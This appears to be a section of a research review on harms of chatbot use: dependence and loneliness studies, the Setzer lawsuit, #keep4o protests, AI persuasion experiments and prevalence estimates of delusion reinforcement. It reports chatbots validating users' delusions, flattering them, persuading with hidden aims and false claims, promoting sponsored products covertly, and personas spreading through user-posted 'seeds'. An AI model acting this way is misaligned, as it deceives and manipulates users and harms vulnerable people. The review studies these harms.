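*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports the most direct trial of dependence on ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use the chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

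None of the assigned conditions significantly affected any of these outcomes. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse in every condition. People who trusted the chatbot more or were more attracted to it also tended to be more dependent on it.

The trial randomised the chatbot's voice but not the amount of use, so the second result can't establish that heavy use is harmful. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots heavily. The trial also had no comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot.

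Longer studies suggest that chatbot use can increase loneliness and that loneliness can lead people to use chatbots. Moen describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. The Aalto researchers compared Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users with posts by control groups, covering the year before and the year after the users started using the app. Signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased more in the Replika users' posts. But interviewees said they had turned to AI when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up, and people in those situations may get worse even without a chatbot.

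*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots, 217 described theirs as some kind of companion, up from 173 in the first survey. People who kept up intensive use spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being, but the estimated effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being, so they can't establish which changed first.

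A trial can avoid this problem by assigning people to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after access returned, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again.

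This is the best evidence here that ordinary chatbot use can cause loneliness, though the effect is small. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings, so those who expected a break from AI to help may have reported feeling better for that reason. General well-being did not improve.

Zhao and colleagues studied ChatGPT rather than companion chatbots, and 84% of their participants used it mostly for productivity. During a break from ChatGPT, some asked friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have typed. Chatbots can therefore displace human contact without any emotional bond, by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other. Participants who had held an account for longer benefited more from the break, but those who used ChatGPT for more hours a day did not.

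### The death of Sewell Setzer

Averages from trials provide little information about the most vulnerable users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character, and that he had withdrawn from his family and other activities. She also alleged that in their last exchange the chatbot had urged him to come home to it.

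In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without publishing the terms, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused his death. If the allegations are accurate, the case shows both parts of dependence, because the chatbot displaced other relationships and he could not give it up.

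### Protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that the company brought the old model back for paying users. Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

Some of the users who protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o were grieving. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared GPT-4o to a close friend and wrote, "I cried all morning." Others complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly or contradicted itself. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) expressed some form of attachment to the model. Of those, 93 also described relying on it for practical tasks.

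*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyses a far larger collection, in which its researchers could classify about 57,000 posts. Besides companionship and loss, users discussed notice periods, how fast a company should retire a model, and whether customers should have a right to keep one. About 11% of the posts concerned the campaign itself. A company can't tell from the number of posts how many users are dependent, because campaigners post repeatedly and contented users rarely post.

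In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, Adele Lopez described Reddit users who had become loyal to their chatbots. The chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had taken on similar mystical personas that talked about spirals and awakening. The users posted "seeds", texts meant to produce the same persona in other people's chats, and wrote manifestos for AI rights. Lopez called the personas parasitic because users worked to spread them, sometimes apparently to their own detriment.

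She selected her evidence from public posts, so it can't show how common this is, and some of the users may have been playing a game. The behaviour is plausible, though, because one user in the Stanford chat logs preserved a chatbot's personality in much the same way. If some personas produce texts that users want to copy and others don't, the first kind will spread even if the chatbot has no plan.

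### Deceived, dependent or stating a preference

People may fight for a chatbot because they are deceived about it, depend on it, or simply prefer it, and their posts could look the same in each case. Crying over a chatbot doesn't prove deception or dependence, because people also cry over friends they were right to love.

Whether a chatbot deceives a user depends on what she believes. Nobody can settle by experiment whether a chatbot is conscious, but some claims are easy to check, such as that it thinks about the user between conversations. If she would give up the campaign once she understood how the system works, she was pursuing it because of a false belief. Her belief may come from using the chatbot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a warm model for a month raised participants' belief that AI is really conscious by 4.9 points compared with using a cold one, although they had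 learned nothing new about consciousness. A single conversation had no such effect.

Time away would help distinguish dependence from a settled preference. A user who still wants the old model back after several weeks, with other relationships intact, is more likely to have a settled preference for it than one who is relieved to be rid of it. Zhao and colleagues' method could test this. In their trial, people who had gone two weeks without AI reported using it less afterwards, but the usage records some of them shared didn't confirm a significant difference.

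When assessing a user's preference for a model, it can help to ask whether someone with no attachment to the model could accept the user's reasons. One protester had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, and an unattached person can understand why losing a working tool without notice is a problem. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The word "who" suggests attachment, but someone who doesn't share it could still accept the demand for a choice.

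A user's request can be reasonable even if they depend on the chatbot. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, users reported something like grief, and those most attached to a chatbot have the most to lose from a sudden change. This is a reason to give users notice and make changes gradually. It is a much weaker reason to think the model was good for them, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want the warm models more without any measurable gain in health.

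Researchers have mostly studied the #keep4o users through what they posted around the time of their loss. To tell the three explanations apart, researchers would have to question the same people months later, including those who have stopped posting.

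## Persuasion in conversation

Persuasion moves the user towards a view chosen by someone else, such as a political campaign, a shop or, in most of the research, an experimenter. It differs from sycophancy, in which the chatbot supports whatever view the user brings to it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as changing someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. This includes changing a false belief to a true one, as when a teacher corrects a mistake. Deception leads someone to believe something false, for example through an invented statistic or true statistics picked to mislead. Manipulation has no agreed definition, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, argue that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is hidden. By that standard,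 influence is manipulative when it relies on the other person not knowing its purpose.

A conversation with a chatbot can combine persuasion, deception and manipulation. A fundraiser who tells passers-by how many meals £10 will buy is persuading them. If she claims it will buy twice as many as it does, she is deceiving them. If she gives the right number but pretends to be a passer-by who happens to admire the charity, she is manipulating them, and also deceiving them about who she is. In some of the experiments below, researchers told the chatbot to argue with facts and hide its aim, and some of its claims were wrong.

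Flattery might help chatbots persuade people. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 616 people in the UK. Most of them talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, while a control group only recorded their own views. When the researchers gave the model a stance to maintain, participants' opinions moved towards it. Nearly all the conversations contained sycophancy, but it was not associated with how far opinions moved. This is only weak evidence that flattery doesn't help persuade people, because there were hardly any conversations without it for comparison.

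The model also moved opinions when it had no assigned stance. They shifted towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough, a direction neither the users nor the researchers had chosen.

### From conspiracy theories to elections

Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that personalised conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. They followed participants for two months and described the reduction as durable. Their finding challenges a common view that evidence barely affects conspiracy believers because their beliefs serve needs other than accuracy.

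*Just the Facts* (2026) examined which part of those conversations reduced people's beliefs. Beliefs still fell when the researchers disclosed the chatbot's aim, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies or sent a single tailored message instead. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the chatbot to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. A disinterested reader could have accepted the same evidence, so these participants would not count as targets under the substitution test.

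Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested similar conversations about elections in a study published in Nature in December 2025. In late summer 2024, they had 2,306 Americans chat for about six minutes with a model that was randomly assigned to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

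Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at two to three points and note that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Voters who opposed the model's candidate moved most, but reports differ on which side moved further. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, and The Star's *Studies* (2025) report that Trump voters moved almost four points towards Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives that figure for Harris voters moving towards Trump.

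The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and opponents of the model's candidate moved by about ten points. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on how settled the opinion is, since many Americans had held a firm opinion of Trump for years but few had probably thought much about psychedelics.

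Each participant also heard from only one side. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters in real campaigns hear competing messages and can ignore them. If both candidates had equally good chatbots and voters talked to both, the effects might largely cancel out.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

To find out why some chatbots persuade better than others, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a set position on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

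The table shows how many points each change added to the effect.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, for open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations, for open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
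| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to continue text. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so the 3.5-point difference can't be traced to a particular method.

Hackenburg and colleagues built the second model in the table themselves. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user's opinion, much as preference models are trained to predict approval. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model chose among them. This raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive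 chatbot without access to the largest models.

Knowing about the user added surprisingly little to persuasion, given how much the public worries about tailored propaganda. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The evidence is less consistent on whether conversation itself matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, a difference of 2.94 points. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, perhaps because detecting a three-point difference requires a large sample. The single tailored message in *Just the Facts* also reduced conspiracy beliefs.

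Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies and found that telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to appeal to the user's moral values was less persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the experiments, the chatbot also tended to be more persuasive in conditions where it made more checkable claims.

### Against debaters and canvassers

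A chatbot can produce claims much faster than a person can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing current models with skilled people. The preprint first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

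The human persuaders were well placed to succeed. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues that everyone argued about, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations each.

| Human persuaders | Points moved by the humans | Chatbots' lead in points |
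|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the chatbot that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

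The chatbots lost their lead when the researchers held them to human length and speed, and were then exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Without these limits, the chatbots had written 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters had written about 54 words and taken 95 seconds. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell further than their ratings of how well it had understood them.

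This makes the result narrower than the title suggests. Typed conversation favours whoever can write fastest, and the researchers had disabled pasting, so the humans could not use prepared answers. The humans were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and a doctor or an old friend might do better with 54 words.

### False claims among the facts

Making more claims did not make the chatbots more accurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and compared some of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, and 78% under other instructions.

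They also estimated the effects of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions in one chatbot. It would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% for an average chatbot in the experiments.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing so many facts. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, told Science News that a bot that has to keep producing facts will "run out of good ones". In the election experiments, models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every model to stick to the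 facts.

In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The substitution test gives an unusual result here because the participants already resemble the detached reader. They had no history with the chatbot and, for the most part, little personal stake in the issue. A substitute would have needed time and a search engine to reject the false claims, and nobody can look up 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation. By this report's definitions, the participants made ordinary errors, but on a scale that a human persuader would struggle to cause.

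Chatbots can spread false beliefs with the same method that corrects them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Costello and others, which reports that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Evidence gives the truth an advantage only if the reader or the chatbot's operator checks that evidence.

### How many people change their answer

A shift of ten points on an agreement scale could mean that everyone moved slightly and nobody went from opposition to support, so it does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides.

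In the 2025 British experiments, conversations with GPT-4o moved agreement by about ten points. Suppose 100 participants are spread evenly along the 100-point scale, and everyone near the middle moves up ten points. The ten who started between 40 and 50 would now agree with the position, and the other 90 would stay on the side where they began. More than ten would switch if most people started near the middle of the scale, and fewer if most started near the ends.

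A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained, or about four points. On the same assumption, about four of the ten people would still give their new answer.

Reports from the election experiments give a rough check on this calculation. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention. Opponents had moved by about ten points in Canada and Poland, and by two to four points in the United States. About a third of the American effect on candidate ratings remained after a month. If the changes in voting intention faded at the same rate, one or two in every hundred American participants would still plan to vote differently.

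The effect of a single conversation on opinions fades further over longer periods. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The remaining 1.9 points make it unlikely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

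A brief change of mind can matter if the person acts on it before it fades. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations produced about 13 extra signatures per hundred people in the first experiment and 20 in the second.

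Giving facts works well for changing opinions, but in the second experiment, instructing the chatbot to give facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign a petition. It still added 16 signatures per hundred people. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who already did. A campaign could therefore get its sympathisers to act without changing anyone's mind, and researchers who measure only opinions would miss this effect.

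The comparison with the canvassers gave a similar result for donations. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

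Giving an email address or part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller commitment than donating monthly or making a decision about vaccination. Neither experiment shows whether chatbots could influence those larger decisions as easily.

### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. In the week before the requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether such disclosure protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with the same chatbot, which argued for the policy. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions, including the instruction to hide that aim.

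| What participants saw | Change in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label gave people almost no new information, since 98 to 99% of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved the persuasive effect. People who saw that disclosure also argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative.

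Labels do not seem to help much with written messages either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy. The messages shifted their views by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference among those who believed an AI had written it, those who believed a human expert had, and those told nothing about the author.

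Some earlier research found that labels make a difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that people disliked vaccine messages more when they carried an AI label. In another experiment, people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know who had written it. The vaccine result is about how much people liked the messages, not whether the messages changed their minds. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, too, knowing that an AI had written a reply lowered trust but not influence.

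Disclosing the purpose does not always reduce persuasion. It made little difference to the debunking in *Just the Facts*, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also read the instructions, including the one to conceal the goal. Discovering an attempt to hide something may make people warier than a general warning does, but the experiment did not test the parts of the disclosure separately.

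*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a shopping experiment. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of a book catalogue as "sponsored" and let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them.

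When participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels on the promoted books, 55.5% still chose one, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. A chatbot told to hide its intent persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only 14.6% of its users reported noticing any bias. The hidden-intent chatbot comes closest to manipulation as defined here, because it presented itself as an adviser while working for a seller.

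Even a warning that works can lead readers to discount accurate claims along with inaccurate ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far people's views moved, but not whether the disclosure helped them tell the two kinds of claim apart. The informed users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations had a similar difficulty separating accurate claims from misleading ones. A warning also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, and somebody who wants to deceive people has little reason to publish the chatbot's instructions.

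### Getting the conversation started

Nearly all these experiments paid people to talk to the chatbot. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, so they were willing to talk for longer than they had to. However, they had already signed up for a study, while a campaign has to get the attention of people who are busy with something else.

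Suppose a campaign writes to 100,000 voters and 1,000 of them agree to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes. If 10% of those change their answer, the campaign has won over 100 people, and a month later it may have kept about 40. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would help no more than doubling the number of voters who agree to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness.

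The researchers also ask what the chatbot would replace, a question that one of them, Ben Tappin, raised about flattery too. Much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, so someone who spends ten minutes with a chatbot instead of a partisan website could end up better informed, even if some of the chatbot's claims are wrong.

The difficulty of getting people to start a conversation with a chatbot protects them much less if they already use it. The e-book readers wanted help finding something to read, so the chatbot could promote certain books without first having to attract their attention. A chatbot could bring up politics in the same way. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gave Science News the example of a chatbot that answers a question about dinner by mentioning that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

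None of these experiments measured how much such remarks would change a vote. Most participants cared little even about the books they had chosen. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead, more than 60% in every group took it.

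## How often these harms occur and whether chatbots cause them

Figures on how common these harms are can give the number of cases (such as 38 patients), the rate per conversation or user, or the share of harmful answers that readers fail to catch. Only the last indicates how weak a safeguard readers are.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Two chatbots have a million users each. The first gives 1,000 harmful answers in total, and readers reject 900 of them. The second gives 110, and readers reject 10. Each chatbot harms 100 people, or one user in 10,000, but readers accept 10% of the first chatbot's harmful answers and 91% of the second's.

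To measure how often these harms occur, researchers need to know both what the chatbot wrote and how the reader responded, and most studies cover only one of these. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which chatbots answered simulated users with delusions. Every model reinforced the delusions to some degree, and on average the models offered help or a warning in only about 40% of the turns that called for it. Because the users were simulated, the test can't show how many of the replies a real person would have rejected. Medical records, by contrast, cover patients who came to harm but not people who ignored the same answer.

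### ChatGPT users who show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the largest estimates. The table converts its rates into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
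| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added up. OpenAI has since reported 900 million weekly users. At the same rate, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but both the models and the users have changed since the estimate.

The first two rows count people who seem unwell, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. A man in a manic episode who asks for help with a business plan counts even if ChatGPT urges him to see a doctor. Any service with 800 million users will also have many who would have been ill anyway. The 560,000 figure is therefore not a count of people whom ChatGPT has made psychotic. Au Yeung and colleagues add that nobody outside the company has validated the figures.

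Signs this rare are also hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the company's detection system catches 90% of the users who really show signs of psychosis or mania, and flags 0.07% of all users. The number who really show signs then depends on how often the system flags someone by mistake:

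| Users wrongly flagged, among those without signs | Users who really show signs |
|---|---|
| None | 622,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 356,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 178,000 |
| 7 in 10,000 | None |

A system in the last row would still correctly classify 99.93% of the users without signs. Missed cases can also make the estimate too low. If the system made no false alarms but caught only half of the real cases, the true number would be 1.12 million. The announcement gives no error rates, and OpenAI may have corrected its estimates for known mistakes. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

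### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential. They also measured how common such conversations are, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for the risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions.

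Severe potential for distorting beliefs, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, was the most common of the three at that level. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations each day.

The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with about 5% of those about health and below 1% of those about software development. Software development made up roughly 40% of all conversations, which partly explains why the overall rate is low. A companion app could have a much higher rate even if its replies on personal matters were no worse than Claude's.

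The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. A model can meet that standard and still rate some moderate cases as severe. Because moderate cases greatly outnumber severe ones, even a small share of such errors could greatly inflate the severe rate. The study analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, and the severe rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If 600 of those were really moderate, the severe rate would fall by more than half, although the model would have overrated only about one in eleven moderate cases. Sharma, McCain and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

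They also looked for signs that the user had adopted the distorted belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or reporting having acted on it. They found such signs in 0.048% of all conversations, or about 720. If the 7,200 conversations were all those in the sample with moderate or severe potential, about one in ten of them showed these signs.

This is the closest the study comes to measuring the share of harmful answers that readers accept. The true share could well be higher, because the study couldn't detect users who believed Claude and left without comment. The researchers also found that users in these conversations rarely checked whether the claims were true and mostly built on them. But some users already held the belief before Claude confirmed it, so Claude's answers may have changed their minds less than their remarks suggest.

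A rate per conversation also doesn't measure how many users are affected. If everyone had 20 conversations a week and the severe ones were spread evenly, about 1.5% of users would have one in a given week. If a few people had one every day, far fewer users would be affected, but each much more seriously. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell which case is closer to the truth.

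To look for a trend, the researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had given feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that a distortion had actually occurred became more common that summer, then less common towards the end of the year.

The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. People also began to discuss risky subjects more often, but the rate increased within those subjects too. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

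The mix of feedback may also have changed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about bad code. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the same 20 conversations rise from 2% to 4% of the total. The researchers could not determine how much each explanation contributed.

### Patients' records and reports of harm

Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that Danish researchers searched the clinical notes of psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. The records held more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025 in a region of about 1.4 million people. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and judged that 38 of the patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences.

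In 11 cases, the patient's delusions had become worse. Six patients had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked a chatbot about ways to injure themselves, and five with eating disorders had used one to fixate on calories. Thirty-two patients appeared to benefit from using chatbots to learn about their symptoms, for informal therapy or for company.

The Danish figure of 38 out of 54,000, or 0.07%, matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. The Danish figure covers several kinds of harm among psychiatric patients over almost three years, while OpenAI's covers all ChatGPT users in a single week. The Danish figure is probably too low, because doctors in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". A patient's account of chatbot use, recorded in a note, doesn't prove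 that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. The people who sent them believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Ninety-five reports came from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide.

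People chose to send these reports, so the collection can't show how often the harms occur. It is also not independent of the chat logs and interviews in earlier studies, because those studies recruited some of their participants through the same organisation or its community.

### A survey of readers' friends

Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes a survey that its author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gave his readers without telling them the subject beforehand. He asked whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent was reporting on about 150 people, or 623,400 in total, which gave a rate of about one case in 8,000. He rounded this to a yearly rate of one in 10,000, since chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

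To check the method, he also asked how many of these people were called Michael or had an identical twin. The answers came close to the known rates, which suggests that 150 was a reasonable guess. But delusions are harder to count this way than names, because people may hide a delusion from their friends, or their friends may blame it on a chatbot without good reason. The respondents' circles may also be unusual, since readers of a blog that often discusses AI are more interested in it than most people.

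Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to describe real cases:

| Person before and after using the chatbot | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| Had no known risk factors and developed odd beliefs but otherwise stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| Had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic | 6 |

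Counting only the last group gives Alexander's stricter estimate of one in 100,000 people a year. In the Danish region, his looser estimate would mean about 140 cases a year and the stricter one about 14. The Danish researchers found 11 patients with worsened delusions in almost three years, but they could find only cases where a patient had mentioned a chatbot and somebody had written it down. Also, few people used chatbots at the start of that period, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other.

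### Three explanations for the same cases

Controlled experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's opinions, and they provide weaker evidence that using chatbots can add to loneliness. The most direct experiment to test whether chatbots cause delusions would be unethical.

At least three explanations remain. Chatbots may induce delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an existing illness. They may also attract people who are already falling ill, because a chatbot replies patiently at any hour, which appeals to someone who can't sleep and whose friends have begun to object to what they say. In that case, the chatbot may supply the content of the delusion without affecting whether the person becomes ill.

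The explanations predict different things:

| What researchers could observe | Chatbots induce delusions | Chatbots worsen an illness | Chatbots attract people already falling ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person before heavy use | Well | Ill, but stable or mildly affected | Ill and getting worse |
| First episodes of psychosis in the population | More | About the same | About the same |
| Relapses and hospital admissions | Possibly more | More | About the same |
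| After the person stops using the chatbot | Delusion tends to fade | Partial improvement | Little change |

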